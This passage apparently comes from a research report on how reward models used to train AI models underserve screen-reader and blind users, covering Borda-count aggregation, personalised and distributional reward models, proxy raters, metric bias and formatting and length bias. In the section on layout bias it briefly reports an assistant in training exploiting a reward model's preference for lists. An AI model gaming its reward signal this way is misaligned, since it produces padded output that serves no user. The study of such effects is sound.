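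Suppose screen-reader users do get into the pool and their labels survive the filters. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out how much those labels then count. They proved that an ordinary reward model, fitted to choices that depend on hidden context, ranks responses by Borda count, which is a well-known voting rule. They define the Borda count of a response a as its average chance of being preferred across the n responses in the set:

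BC(a) = (1/n) × [p(a,b₁) + p(a,b₂) + … + p(a,bₙ)]

Each p(a,b) is the share of comparisons with b that a wins, pooled across raters of every kind. A response's Borda count (BC) is close to 1 if it nearly always wins and close to 0 if it nearly always loses. According to the theorem, a has a higher fitted score than b exactly when BC(a) is higher than BC(b).

In the best fit, the total wins that the scores predict for each response match the wins it actually received, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores from growing without limit. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the ranking by score must match the ranking by wins. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model flexible enough to give every response its own score, which are conditions that real training only approximates.

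With two answers, the Borda count reduces to a majority vote. Suppose raters who see the table choose A 80 per cent of the time, and screen-reader users choose it 10 per cent of the time. If screen-reader users make up a share s of the choices, the pooled preference for A is p = 0.8 − 0.7s, and the Bradley-Terry fit puts A ahead of B by ln(p / (1 − p)). The last column of the table shows how often the trained assistant would give A if it began by giving A and B equally often and β was 0.5.

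| Screen-reader users' share of choices | Pooled preference for A | A's lead in reward | Assistant gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | 94% |
| 2% | 78.6% | 1.30 | 93% |
| 5% | 76.5% | 1.18 | 91% |
| 20% | 66% | 0.66 | 79% |
| about 43% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 100% | 10% | −2.20 | 1% |

Raising the share of screen-reader users among the raters from zero to 5 per cent lowers A's lead by about 0.2 points, and the assistant still gives A nine times out of ten. A falls behind only when screen-reader users make up more than about 43 per cent of the pool, so A would still win in a pool that matched the population.

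Some common practices reduce the minority's influence further. If a developer shows each pair to three randomly chosen raters and keeps only the majority verdict, A wins 86 per cent of the time in the pool with 5 per cent screen-reader users. Its lead becomes 1.82, larger than the 1.39 it had when one sighted rater judged each pair.

A developer could give the minority's choices extra weight. At a 5 per cent share, each screen-reader user's choice would have to count about 14 times for B to tie with A. Any more weight would make B the preferred answer for everyone, including the sighted users, who mostly want A. A model that gives each answer the same score for every user can't serve both groups if these are the only two answers available.

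Mentioning a screen reader in the prompt helps only if raters take it into account. If the developer assigns prompts at random, 95 per cent of the raters who see these prompts will still be sighted. A simple remedy would be to send them to raters who use screen readers.

### A third answer, and how much is at stake

The 43 per cent threshold applies to a choice between A and B. Suppose a third answer, C, names the cheapest plan in its first sentence and then gives the table. Sighted raters, 60 per cent of this pool, rank A first, C second and B third. Screen-reader users, the other 40 per cent, rank C first, B second and A third. Raters prefer A to C by 60 to 40, but all of them prefer C to B. C's Borda count is 0.63, against 0.57 for A and 0.30 for B, so the reward model scores C highest even though most raters prefer A to C.

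In this example, screen-reader users need to make up only a third of the pool for C to win. The outcome depends on which other answers the developer includes in the comparisons, so adding a compromise answer can matter as much as adding raters. Borda count is also known to give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the sighted raters falsely placed C last, A would win.

A comparison doesn't record how much is at stake, however many answers it includes. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants. Most of the students rating it come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The fitted model learns to leave the grant out, which saves the majority a little time but deprives poorer students of information they need to afford college.

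The same problem can arise with the phone plans. Suppose A is worth one point more than B to each sighted user, but B is worth 30 points more than A to each screen-reader user, who might sign up for the wrong plan if given A. If 5 per cent of users rely on screen readers, B is better by an average of 0.55 points, but A still wins because each comparison counts as one vote.

Reward models rank responses by their average benefit under certain conditions, for example when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. Differences in sight don't meet that condition, because they change the value of a table much more than the value of plain sentences. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method that uses only the raters' choices can recover the ranking by average benefit in every case. They warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous,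 and don't conclude that developers should always favour whoever has most at stake.

### Distributional preference learning

Their response is distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version, it outputs a mean m and a spread d for each response, and the chance that A beats B becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (m_A − m_B) / √(d_A² + d_B²) )

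Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which, like the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. A second version gives each response a probability for every score on a fixed scale. In both versions, a large spread suggests that something missing from the data affects how people judge the response. For answer A, this might be whether the rater can see the table.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's 2022 data, in which raters judged half the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The reward model's input didn't include which half a pair came from. They measured r², the proportion of the variation in scores that the responses account for. In the first version, it was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone, but 0.53 for the two combined, so the method had detected that information was missing.

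A developer can also use the spread to be cautious, by scoring each response near the bottom of its range. On prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1 per cent of the time. The second version, scored at the lowest 1 per cent of its range, did so 13.4 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for the standard model.

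In the phone-plan example, the cautious rule would probably favour B or C, since A is excellent for most people but nearly useless for a few. But the two hidden groups in the experiment were the same size, and a group that made only 2 or 5 per cent of the choices would be much harder to detect. A score taken at the lowest 1 per cent could also miss any group smaller than that. The spread doesn't show why raters disagree, and the cause could as easily be taste as sight, so someone still has to look at the answers with the widest ranges. The spread also can't reflect disagreement between screen-reader users and other raters if the pool includes no screen-reader users.

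### Different scores for different users

Developers can give each group the answer it prefers if the score depends on the user. With separate reward models, A leads by 1.39 for people who see the table, and B leads by 2.20 for screen-reader users. A single model could learn the same two results if it took a description of the user as input.

Dong and colleagues tested such personalised models by comparing eight methods on three datasets. In one dataset, eight existing reward models stood in for eight users, and one simulated user agreed with the majority only 33 per cent of the time. Training a separate model for each user captured that user's preferences, but a single pooled model did not. The method with the best average accuracy, which learns a shared model together with a numerical profile of each user, captured them only partly. A developer who chose a method by its average accuracy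 could therefore pick one that serves the minority less well.

The gains from personalisation depend on how much people disagree. When users had directly opposed preferences, the methods differed by as much as 36 per cent. When five people judged summaries of Reddit posts and mostly agreed, nearly all the methods performed about equally well. If only a few users need a different answer, a developer would probably see little benefit from personalisation in an overall average, even if those users benefit greatly.

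New users' preferences are hard to predict because a model has little data on them. Dong and colleagues found that borrowing the reward model of the most similar existing user did only slightly better than the pooled model. Group preference optimisation, which trains on many users so that it can learn a new user's preferences from a few examples, did much better. With 30 to 300 comparisons from a new user, it approached the accuracy of individual models trained on each user's full data, about 100,000 comparisons.

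Personalisation can also do harm. When the team fine-tuned a reward model on individual users' preferences, its scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20 per cent in the datasets with strong disagreement. A model for screen-reader users would need the same safety tests as the general one, or those users might get worse content even though the format suits them better.

None of this evidence concerns disability. Two of the three datasets use simulated users, who, unlike real people, never contradict themselves, and the underlying language model, Llama 2, is now very old. The results support personalisation as a way to protect a minority preference, but they don't show how many comparisons from blind people a developer would need today.

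A reward model may not need to learn each person's preferences separately. It could take an input such as "the answer will be read aloud" and learn from everyone who listens to answers, including drivers. If listeners made 5 per cent of the comparisons in a dataset of 40,000, they would provide 2,000 examples for that setting.

Users would still have to tell the assistant which setting applies, and some will not want to reveal a disability. In Rechkemmer and Yin's follow-up survey, 11 of the 19 disabled workers who talked to others about their work had never mentioned their condition, and six of those 11 were worried about privacy or discrimination. Turning on a setting for spoken answers, which anyone might use, would reveal less than answering a question about eyesight.

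## Seeing: do sighted raters' judgements match those of blind users?

A proxy rater judges answers on behalf of people whose abilities the rater doesn't share, as when a sighted person rates answers for blind users. Rater pools include so few blind people that developers rely mostly on proxy raters to learn what works for blind users. This would do little harm if sighted and blind people usually preferred the same answers.

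The best evidence comes from image descriptions, the short texts that a screen reader speaks in place of a picture. Several teams have asked both sighted people and blind and low-vision (BLV) people to judge the same descriptions. (People with low vision have some sight, but glasses don't correct it enough for ordinary reading.) No one seems to have published such a comparison for everyday chat answers like the two about phone plans, so any conclusion about those is an inference.

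### Sixty-eight descriptions

The most careful comparison is by Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*. They placed each of 18 images in three different Wikipedia articles. A photograph of a church, for example, illustrated the articles on building materials, roofs and the Christian cross. Crowdworkers then described the images for people who couldn't see them, without any advice on what to include. Their descriptions averaged about 25 words.

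Next, 16 blind or low-vision (BLV) people and 59 sighted people rated descriptions alongside the article text. The comparison covers 68 descriptions, each rated by four BLV participants. One of the 16 reported low vision, and the others were blind, nearly blind or able to perceive only light. Participants used five-point scales to rate how good a description was overall, how well it let them imagine the image, whether it covered relevant details, whether it left out irrelevant ones, and how well the image fitted the article.

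The sighted participants rated each description twice. The first time, they had only the article and the description, as the BLV participants did. Then the image appeared, and they could change their ratings.

Blind and low-vision (BLV) participants' average ratings correlated with sighted participants' on every question, and whether the sighted participants had seen the image made little difference. The groups also seemed to value similar things. Relevance to the article predicted BLV participants' overall ratings about as strongly as being able to imagine the image did, and Kreiss and colleagues found that relevance mattered in the sighted ratings too.

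Blind and low-vision (BLV) participants tended to give longer descriptions higher overall ratings, and length accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in those ratings. Sighted participants' ratings had no significant correlation with length. Popular guidelines for describing images often recommend short descriptions, but the BLV participants' ratings don't support that advice.

Later data suggest this split is less sharp. In *ContextRef*, by Kreiss, Zelikman and colleagues, sighted crowdworkers gave 768 ratings of 204 descriptions written by Wikipedia editors. These raters did favour longer descriptions, with a correlation of 0.27. The team suggests that the larger dataset made the effect easier to detect, which is plausible because a study of 68 descriptions would miss a true correlation of 0.27 about four times in ten. The 15 per cent figure for BLV participants corresponds to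 a correlation of about 0.39, so both groups may prefer longer descriptions, BLV people somewhat more strongly. But the two figures come from different descriptions by different writers, and ContextRef had no BLV raters.

Length may also be a proxy for detail. In *When More Words Say Less* (Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss, 2026), 30 online participants chose between descriptions of the same image. When two descriptions were equally long, participants preferred the one with more detail to the one with more padding. The study reports no BLV participants, but BLV people could easily have the same preference, because a longer description usually tells them more about the image. If so, a reward model that learned only that blind users like length would reward padding as well as detail.

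Automatic scores can favour descriptions that are worse for blind users. ContextRef includes scores based on the probability a language model assigns to a description. All of these scores rose when the researchers repeated the description, although repetition is especially annoying with a screen reader because it is hard to skip ahead.

"Long" is also relative. *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (Huh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which eight blind or low-vision people mostly preferred experts' long answers, which averaged 41 words, to crowdworkers' short ones, which averaged fewer than two. The participants ranked short answers higher when the question asked for one fact, such as the colour of a T-shirt. None of this suggests that blind users would want the 350 words of comment in answer A.

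Asking BLV people directly costs much more. Most sighted participants in the 2022 study took 20 to 30 minutes and earned $6.15, while most BLV participants took 1.5 to 2.5 hours and earned $75. That is about twelve times as much per person, not including recruitment costs. The BLV participants also answered open-ended questions about the descriptions, so the times don't measure reading speed.

### Automatic scores and the two groups

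Developers often use automatic metrics instead of raters. The metrics in these studies are simpler than a reward model, so it is easier to see how a scoring method can favour one group.

CLIPScore measures how closely a description matches an image by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each one. When Kreiss and colleagues paired descriptions with the wrong images, the average score fell from 0.73 to 0.43, so the metric could detect mismatched descriptions. But among the real descriptions, its scores correlated with neither group's ratings. CLIPScore ignores the article, so a description of a gazebo gets the same score whether the article is about gazebos or sculpture. Similarly, a reward function r(x,y) has no variable for the user.

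The team tried adding the article to the calculation:

score = d · c + d · (i − c) / |i − c|

Here d, c and i are the embeddings of the description, the article text (its context) and the image, each scaled to length one. The first term rewards a description for matching the article, and the second rewards it for covering what the image adds to the article. Dividing by |i − c| scales i − c to length one too. Without this step, the c terms would cancel, leaving the original CLIPScore.

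The table shows how each version correlated with people's ratings, with the original CLIPScore first and the version with context second.

| Raters | Overall quality | Can imagine the image | Relevant details | No irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLV | 0.08 → 0.20 | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.09 → 0.20 | 0.09 → 0.14 |
| Sighted, before seeing the image | −0.01 → 0.24 | 0.06 → 0.32 | 0.00 → 0.19 | −0.17 → −0.02 |
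| Sighted, after seeing the image | 0.14 → 0.33 | Not asked | 0.11 → 0.24 | −0.08 → 0.05 |

Context improved every correlation, but the correlation for overall quality reached 0.33 with sighted raters who had seen the image and only 0.20 with BLV raters. With 68 descriptions, a correlation below about 0.24 could easily be due to chance, and all the BLV correlations are below that. A developer who checked the new metric only against sighted people's ratings would overestimate how well it serves BLV users.

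A metric can also match BLV ratings largely because of description length. SPURTS, which scores the text without using the image, correlated with the BLV participants' overall ratings but not with the sighted participants'. Length alone explained 15.2 per cent of the variation in BLV ratings, and adding SPURTS raised this only to 16.6 per cent. Because SPURTS can't detect a false description, rewarding high scores could produce long, fluent descriptions of things that aren't in the picture.

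### How counting words can favour one group

In *Reference-Based Metrics Are Biased Against Blind and Low-Vision Users' Image Description Preferences*, Kapur and Kreiss (2024) reused the ratings from 2022 to test three older metrics that compare a description with references, which people have written for the same image. BLEU counts matching runs of one to four words, METEOR also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. All of them, including the four versions of BLEU, correlated more strongly with sighted ratings than with BLV ratings.

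Nobody designed these metrics to favour sighted people. BLEU was originally a way to evaluate machine translation. An invented example shows how the bias could arise. Suppose the only reference is "a white gazebo stands in a park", and BLEU-1, the version that counts single words, scores two descriptions:

- "A gazebo stands in a green park" has seven words, six of which match the reference, so it scores 0.86.
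- "A white gazebo with six open sides and a domed roof stands in a park beside a stone sculpture" has 19 words. It includes all seven words of the reference, but its score is 7/19, or 0.37.

The longer description contains everything in the reference and more. If the additions are accurate, a blind or low-vision reader may well prefer it, but the metric penalizes every word that isn't in the reference. The score therefore depends on what the sighted person who wrote the reference thought worth mentioning.

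The metrics' real scores had no significant correlation with description length. Kapur and Kreiss think this may explain part of the bias, since BLV participants preferred longer descriptions but the metrics did not score them higher. Context may also contribute. When the researchers mixed in references written for other articles, two versions of BLEU matched BLV ratings less well but matched sighted ratings no worse.

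Noise could also explain the metrics' lower correlation with the BLV averages. Each BLV average came from only four ratings. If those averages were noisier than the sighted ones, even a metric that favoured neither group would correlate less with them. The metrics also all scored the same 68 descriptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Current model judges compare meanings rather than counting words, but they can still penalise details that a reference leaves out. *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (Venugopalan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied audio description, which is narration of what is happening in a video, spoken during pauses in the soundtrack. When a language model scored the accuracy of AI-written descriptions by comparing them with human-written ones, its scores had a correlation of −0.26 with accuracy ratings from blind and low-vision listeners. When a model judged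 the descriptions against the video, the correlation was 0.24. Both figures come from 28 evaluations by seven people, and either could be due to chance.

Pairs of professionals, one blind and one sighted, wrote the human descriptions in that project. A blind co-writer probably makes a reference description more useful to blind listeners, but a judge can still mark down correct details that the pair left out.

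### Charts and photographs

The groups disagree more clearly about charts. Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2021), in *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions*, divided the content of chart descriptions into four levels. They asked 30 blind and 90 sighted readers to rank four descriptions of each chart, one for each level, by usefulness.

| Content of the description | Blind readers | Sighted readers |
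|---|---|---|
| How the chart is built, such as its axes and colours | Less useful | Less useful |
| Statistics, such as the highest value or the average | More useful | Less useful |
| Overall trends and exceptions | More useful | More useful |
| Background and explanations, such as the cause of a fall in share prices | Less useful | More useful |

In their comments, 63 per cent of blind readers said descriptions should leave out the author's interpretation and background information. One wanted the information "simply laid out, not peppered with subjective commentary". Among sighted readers, 41 per cent said the most useful descriptions told a story or drew out an important conclusion, and only 4 per cent wanted such material left out. If people feel the same way about phone plans, sighted raters will give answer A too much credit for the comment after its table.

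But the sighted readers were saying what they themselves would find useful in a description of a chart they could see, not what a blind reader would. Someone who can read the numbers off a chart gains little from a description that repeats them, but an explanation adds something new. Sighted raters who follow the InstructGPT instruction to pick the output they would like to receive are in much the same position. Raters who know they are judging for a blind person might do better, as the sighted participants in the 2022 study seem to have done.

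The two groups of readers differed in more than sight. Lundgard and Satyanarayan recruited the blind readers through friends and Twitter, and most had a bachelor's degree. The sighted readers came from a paid survey site, and their most common qualification was a high school diploma. This difference in education could explain some of the disagreement about commentary.

Another possible remedy is to hide the picture from sighted raters so that they have the same information as a blind user. Huh and colleagues tested this with questions that BLV people had asked about their own photographs. Twenty BLV and 20 sighted evaluators compared answers from GPT-4V, Gemini and human experts. Only some of the sighted evaluators saw the photograph, and some of the BLV evaluators received a short description of it.

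All the groups ranked the answers from GPT-4V and the experts above Gemini's, but they differed on particular qualities. Blind and low-vision (BLV) evaluators found Gemini's shorter answers more relevant, because GPT-4V often added unwanted details, such as what was around a shirt when the question was about the shirt's colour. They also found GPT-4V's remarks about blurry photographs repetitive unless the remarks explained why it couldn't answer.

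Sighted evaluators who could see the photographs marked down Gemini's answers because some were wrong. Blind and low-vision (BLV) evaluators couldn't see the mistakes and rated the answers from all three sources as plausible. Sighted evaluators without the photograph were less trusting than BLV evaluators and less bothered by extra details. Huh and colleagues conclude that these sighted evaluators' ratings are "not a strong proxy" for BLV preferences.

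Hiding the picture doesn't give a sighted person a blind person's experience of what is useful. It also takes away a sighted rater's main advantage, the ability to check an answer against the image. In the 2022 study, sighted ratings matched BLV ratings slightly better after the image appeared, which is one reason ContextRef relies mainly on ratings from that stage.

### When a stand-in is good enough

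There is a reasonable case for using sighted raters. In the 2022 study, they agreed with BLV participants about which descriptions were generally good or bad, and in Huh and colleagues' study, every group put the same source last. In the 2026 audio description study, a model judge's clarity scores correlated similarly with sighted people's ratings (0.45) and BLV people's ratings (0.39).

However, the descriptions in the 2022 study ranged from very poor to very good, and almost anyone can tell those apart. Preference data usually pair responses from the same model or closely related ones, which tend to be much closer in quality. More of the choices then depend on the things sighted raters and blind users disagree about.

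To see how much this could matter, suppose sighted raters judge only a response's general quality, while BLV raters judge the same quality plus something that matters only to them. General quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 and the extra part with a standard deviation of 0.5. If both parts are independent and follow a normal distribution, the groups' ratings have a correlation ρ of 0.89. The share of random pairs on which they choose the same response is:

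agreement = 1 − arccos(ρ) / π

That gives 85 per cent agreement. Now suppose the same raters judge responses that all come from one good model, so the standard deviation of general quality is only 0.25. The correlation drops to 0.45 and agreement to 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Sighted raters could therefore be good at removing bad responses but poor at choosing between two good ones. If so, they become less reliable substitutes for BLV people as assistants improve, even if the two groups still agree closely on an old test set.

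A developer can also divide the rating task between sighted and BLV raters. Sighted raters are well placed to judge whether a description matches the image, and BLV raters to judge whether it includes the right details and is easy to follow. Venugopalan and colleagues divided the task roughly this way.

BLV raters won't always agree with one another either. The participants in *Describe Now* (2024) generally wanted more detail for films than for cooking videos, but preferences varied from person to person. When 40 BLV people compared video descriptions for *VideoA11y* (2025), 28 praised the clarity of the AI-written ones and 25 praised the detail. A fair test of sighted raters would check whether they agree with BLV people about as often as BLV people agree with one another. If two BLV raters make the same choice 70 per cent of the time, a sighted rater who matches one of them 65 per cent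 of the time is doing quite well. The studies here mostly report group averages, which don't show how often individual raters agree.

### How far the evidence goes

The studies are small, with seven to 40 BLV participants each. The 2022 ratings all concern images on Wikipedia, and Kapur and Kreiss's results are based on the same ratings. GPT-4V and the version of Gemini in Huh and colleagues' study are now very old, and BLEU and CLIPScore are a poor guide to how current reward models behave. People's preferences probably change more slowly than the models do, so the comparisons between BLV and sighted raters are more likely to still hold than the results for particular metrics.

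No direct replication of the 2022 comparison seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The resources required are probably one reason. *Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control* (2026) describes an evaluation with 347 sighted people, 40 BLV people and seven professional describers as resource-intensive and difficult to replicate. *CANVAS* (2026) cites a study by An and colleagues that is consistent with the earlier work, in which automatic metrics only weakly captured BLV people's preferences among AI-written descriptions. Other researchers have started building tests around BLV users' needs, such as Sightation and VL-GuideData, which *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025) uses to evaluate scoring models.

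For the phone-plan example, the largest gap in these studies is layout. Nearly all the texts were plain sentences, so the results concern what sighted raters think a blind person wants to know, not whether those raters would notice that a colour-coded table stops working when a screen reader reads it aloud.

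## Reading: length, layout and listening time

Raters can judge an answer without reading all of it. If they skip a long comment, a reward model can't learn from their ratings that the comment is tiresome to read.

### How people read the answers they judge

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded how 59 Mechanical Turk workers read answers from AI models. In 1,336 tasks, workers picked a topic they wanted to learn about, asked at least three questions, and either scored one answer at a time or compared two side by side. About ten times a second, the website logged the mouse's position and used the webcam to estimate where on the page the worker was looking.

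On average, workers paid most attention to the early part of an answer, especially when the answer was long. But some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and reread the earlier part, and some barely read the answer at all. These workers had chosen their own topics, so raters who judge answers to strangers' questions might well read less.

Reward models that saw only the question and the two answers predicted a worker's choice about 55 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, reached 64 per cent by using features such as how long the worker spent on each answer and how far down they got. Chang and colleagues then used these predictions to train eight small language models. When the predictions used mouse movements but not gaze, the trained models' answers became about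 11 per cent shorter and a model judge gave them higher scores. Training with a text-only reward model barely changed the length.

Records of how people read could therefore help developers cut padding, but a blind person who reads without gaze or a mouse leaves no such record. The study also required gaze tracking to be at least 70 per cent accurate, which would probably exclude most blind people. The nearest equivalent would be a log of where the speech stopped and which passages the user replayed, but usually only the screen reader has that information, not the web page.

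Workers tended to spend longer reading the answers they liked, so the model learned to treat longer reading time as a sign of approval. Someone with dyslexia may spend longer on an answer because it is hard to read, and a model trained this way could rate that answer higher as a result.

### How reward models come to favour length and layout

Researchers usually measure length and layout with simple counts. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examined word count and features such as bold type, lists, emoji and links. In about 50,000 comparisons by users of a public chatbot site, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. In a separate dataset judged by GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239. People and GPT-4 both tended to favour bold type and lists, but only GPT-4 also favoured emoji and links.

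Longer answers often contain more information, so those averages alone don't prove a bias. Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner test by copying answers without a particular feature, such as bold type or emoji, and having models choose between the two versions. A neutral model would choose the formatted version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose it 89.5 per cent of the time for bold type and 86.75 per cent for emoji. FsfairX, an open reward model, chose bold type 95.5 per cent of the time but emoji only 15 per cent.

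The team also tested how little data it takes to create such a preference. They first removed every example with a list from the training data. A reward model trained on the rest scored the version with a list higher 51 per cent of the time. They then added pairs in which the winner had a list and the loser was the same answer without one. When these pairs made up just 0.7 per cent of the data, the figure rose to 77.5 per cent. The same share of pairs with bold type raised the preference for bold from 57.5 to 88 per cent.

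The effect was probably so large partly because nothing else in the data contradicted the added pairs, as other comparisons might in an ordinary dataset. A lack of contradicting comparisons could also help screen-reader users. Prompts that mention a screen reader are presumably rare in preference data, so a few hundred careful comparisons by people who use one might be enough to change how a model scores tables for those prompts. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

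An assistant in training readily exploits a reward model's bias toward lists, because adding a list is easier than improving an answer. In the 2024 experiments, the effect was greatest when the assistant kept writing new answers for the reward model to score.

Newer model judges behave similarly. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five of them with human readers on 30 pairs of answers. Four of the judges chose the version with markdown 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did. The sample is small, but a 40-point gap is large enough to take seriously.

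### Removing the reward for format

When Zhang and colleagues deleted every formatted answer from the training data, they lost 57 per cent of their pairs, and the resulting reward model was worse at judging content.

Their alternative is a reward model with two outputs, or heads, one for quality and one for format. During training, the sum of the two has to explain the raters' choices. An extra term in the loss separates them:

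extra loss = |ρ(quality score, count)| − ρ(format score, count)

Here "count" is the number of bold words or list items in an answer, and ρ is a correlation measured across a batch of answers. The loss falls when the quality score is uncorrelated with the count and the format score is strongly correlated with it. After training, developers can drop the format head and use only the quality score. In the team's tests, a standard reward model chose answers with lists 92.5 per cent of the time and answers with bold type 89 per cent of the time. With the correction, these rates fell to 53 and 50.5 per cent, and accuracy on other comparisons stayed about the same.

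Other corrections can be applied to a finished reward model without retraining it. The simplest is a length penalty, such as 0.001 points for every character. Answer A's comment is 230 words longer than B's, or about 1,400 characters, so A would lose 1.4 points relative to B. That would erase the 1.39-point lead A had when all the raters could see the table, even though 80 per cent of them preferred A.

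Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) measured this kind of trade-off on RM-Bench, a test for reward models, in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. A length penalty raised the accuracy of one reward model, FsfairX, from 50 to 60 per cent when the better answer was plain, but lowered it from 88 to 82 per cent when the better answer was elaborate.

Shinoda and colleagues propose a gentler method. They find the neurons in a reward model whose activity tracks features such as the number of characters, paragraph breaks or bold markers. When the model scores an answer, they hold those neurons at their median values, so differences in format affect the score less. The method changes fewer than 2 per cent of the neurons and mostly avoids the trade-off, but its benefits are smaller. FsfairX's accuracy on the plain answers fell from 49.8 to 49.0 per cent, while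 a smaller model's rose from 45.7 to 47.6 per cent.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only the last step of the calculation, in which the reward model multiplies its internal representation of an answer by a list of weights, w. They estimate the direction C in which that representation moves as answers get longer, then remove some of the weight that points the same way:

new w = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

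If λ is 1, movement along C no longer affects the score, and a smaller λ removes only part of the effect. The method can make similar edits for six other attributes, including formatting, emoji and confidence. Choosing which edits to apply requires the answers and their scores, but no data on which answers people preferred.

To test it, the team built Arena-StyleConflict from 1,000 real votes. In each pair, one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much markdown, but the person chose the shorter one. On average, five reward models agreed with the person 32.8 per cent of the time. The score was low partly because the team had picked cases that go against the usual pattern. But even after editing, the models averaged only 50.8 per cent, so they were about as good as chance at recognising when someone wanted the shorter answer.

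The edit did help in training. When Liu, Miao and colleagues trained a small assistant against one of the original reward models, its average answer grew from 274 to 331 words. With the edited reward model, the average was 285 words, and a model judge scored the answers higher for quality.

### Too long for the rater or too long for the user

An answer can be longer than the rater wanted, or longer than a particular user can manage. These corrections address only the first problem, because researchers judge them mostly by how well the scores match human choices or benchmark labels. *Judging the Judges* defines bias as "a systematic preference that human readers do not share". By that definition, a reward model that favours tables as often as sighted people do is unbiased.

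*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models matched human preferences more closely on structure than on any other feature it tested, with an average error of about 15 per cent. This should benefit users who resemble the people in the study, but it suggests that matching the raters even more closely would solve little of the problem for users who can't take in the structure at a glance.

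Suppose that A's table makes it worth one point more than B to everyone, and that each extra second of reading or listening lowers a response's value by 0.02 points. A rater who stops reading A's comment after 120 words spends about as long on it as on B, and so prefers A by about one point. A user who listens to both at 150 words a minute spends 92 seconds longer on A and prefers B by 0.84 points. A reward model that matched the rater perfectly would still rank A above B, which is the wrong order for the listener.

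### Reading and listening rates

The time it takes to read or listen to an answer depends heavily on the person. According to *A Lingering Question Addressed*, people silently read about 240 to 260 words a minute on average and can understand speech well at up to about 275. Ordinary speech runs at 120 to 180 words a minute, but experienced screen-reader users sometimes set their software to 500.

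*Expanding a Large Inclusive Study of Human Listening Rates* (Bragg, Reinecke and Ladner, 2021) reports on an online study of 1,409 volunteers, 268 of them visually impaired. Participants heard words and short sentences in a synthetic voice, then answered questions about them or typed what they had heard. The speech got faster when they did well and slower when they didn't. On average, participants could follow about 298 words a minute.

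Visually impaired people had an average listening rate of 301 words a minute, and sighted people 297. But visually impaired people under 45 were typically the fastest listeners, and those over 45 the slowest. People who had used screen readers for longer tended to listen faster, though the effect was weaker at older ages. Fewer than half of the visually impaired participants used a screen reader. A developer therefore can't assume that a blind user listens quickly.

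A 350-word comparison of phone plans is probably harder to follow than one short sentence. Fast speech may also make a speaker's tone harder to hear. *Toward Effective Communication of AI-Based Decisions* (Akter, Swaminathan and Kapadia, 2024) reports surveys in which visually impaired people were better at hearing confidence or doubt in short sentences at up to 1.5 times normal speed, and sighted people at up to twice normal speed. Answer B avoids this difficulty by stating its doubt about the price in words.

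Reading braille is usually slower than listening to speech. *Optimizing Odia Braille Literacy* (2023) cites rates of about 65 to 185 words a minute for expert readers. The students it tested averaged 18 words a minute in Odia, an Indian language.

Dyslexia has a smaller average effect on reading speed. *Early reading at first grade predicts adult reading at age 42* compared 66 adults with dyslexia with 246 typical readers. Those with dyslexia read aloud at 121 words a minute and the typical readers at 144. When reading silently, the adults with dyslexia took 26 per cent longer over each passage and scored lower on comprehension, so the extra time didn't fully make up for the difficulty.

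The table applies these rates to the two phone-plan answers. It leaves out the table in answer A, which would add time, and treats all words as equally easy.

| How the person takes in the answer | Words a minute | A's comment | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent reading, near the average | 238 | 88 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Listening at an ordinary speaking rate | 150 | 140 seconds | 48 seconds |
| Listening at the average limit in Bragg and colleagues' study | 298 | 70 seconds | 24 seconds |
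| Listening at a very fast screen-reader setting | 500 | 42 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Expert braille reading | 65 to 185 | 114 to 323 seconds | 39 to 111 seconds |
| Reading aloud with dyslexia | 121 | 174 seconds | 60 seconds |

A practised listener at 500 words a minute would finish A's comment in less than half the time an average sighted reader would take to read every word. But a sighted reader who skips the comment can find the lowest price in the table in a couple of seconds, faster than anyone could by listening.

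### How a screen reader speaks a formatted answer

A screen reader turns a two-dimensional page into a single sequence of items. *Accessible tables in digital documents* (2019) describes this as a particular constraint for tables, because sighted readers understand them by looking across rows and down columns. A listener can't glance at one cell, but if the app has coded the table properly, they can move down the price column with keyboard commands and hear each price in turn. Otherwise, they may hear the prices mixed up with data allowances and contract lengths.

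These differences add up over a whole task. *Adapting Online Customer Reviews for Blind Users* (2025) cites research in which screen-reader users were typically about ten times slower than sighted people at the same web tasks. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites another comparison, in which blind people took an average of 106 seconds to go through search results and sighted people took about 36.

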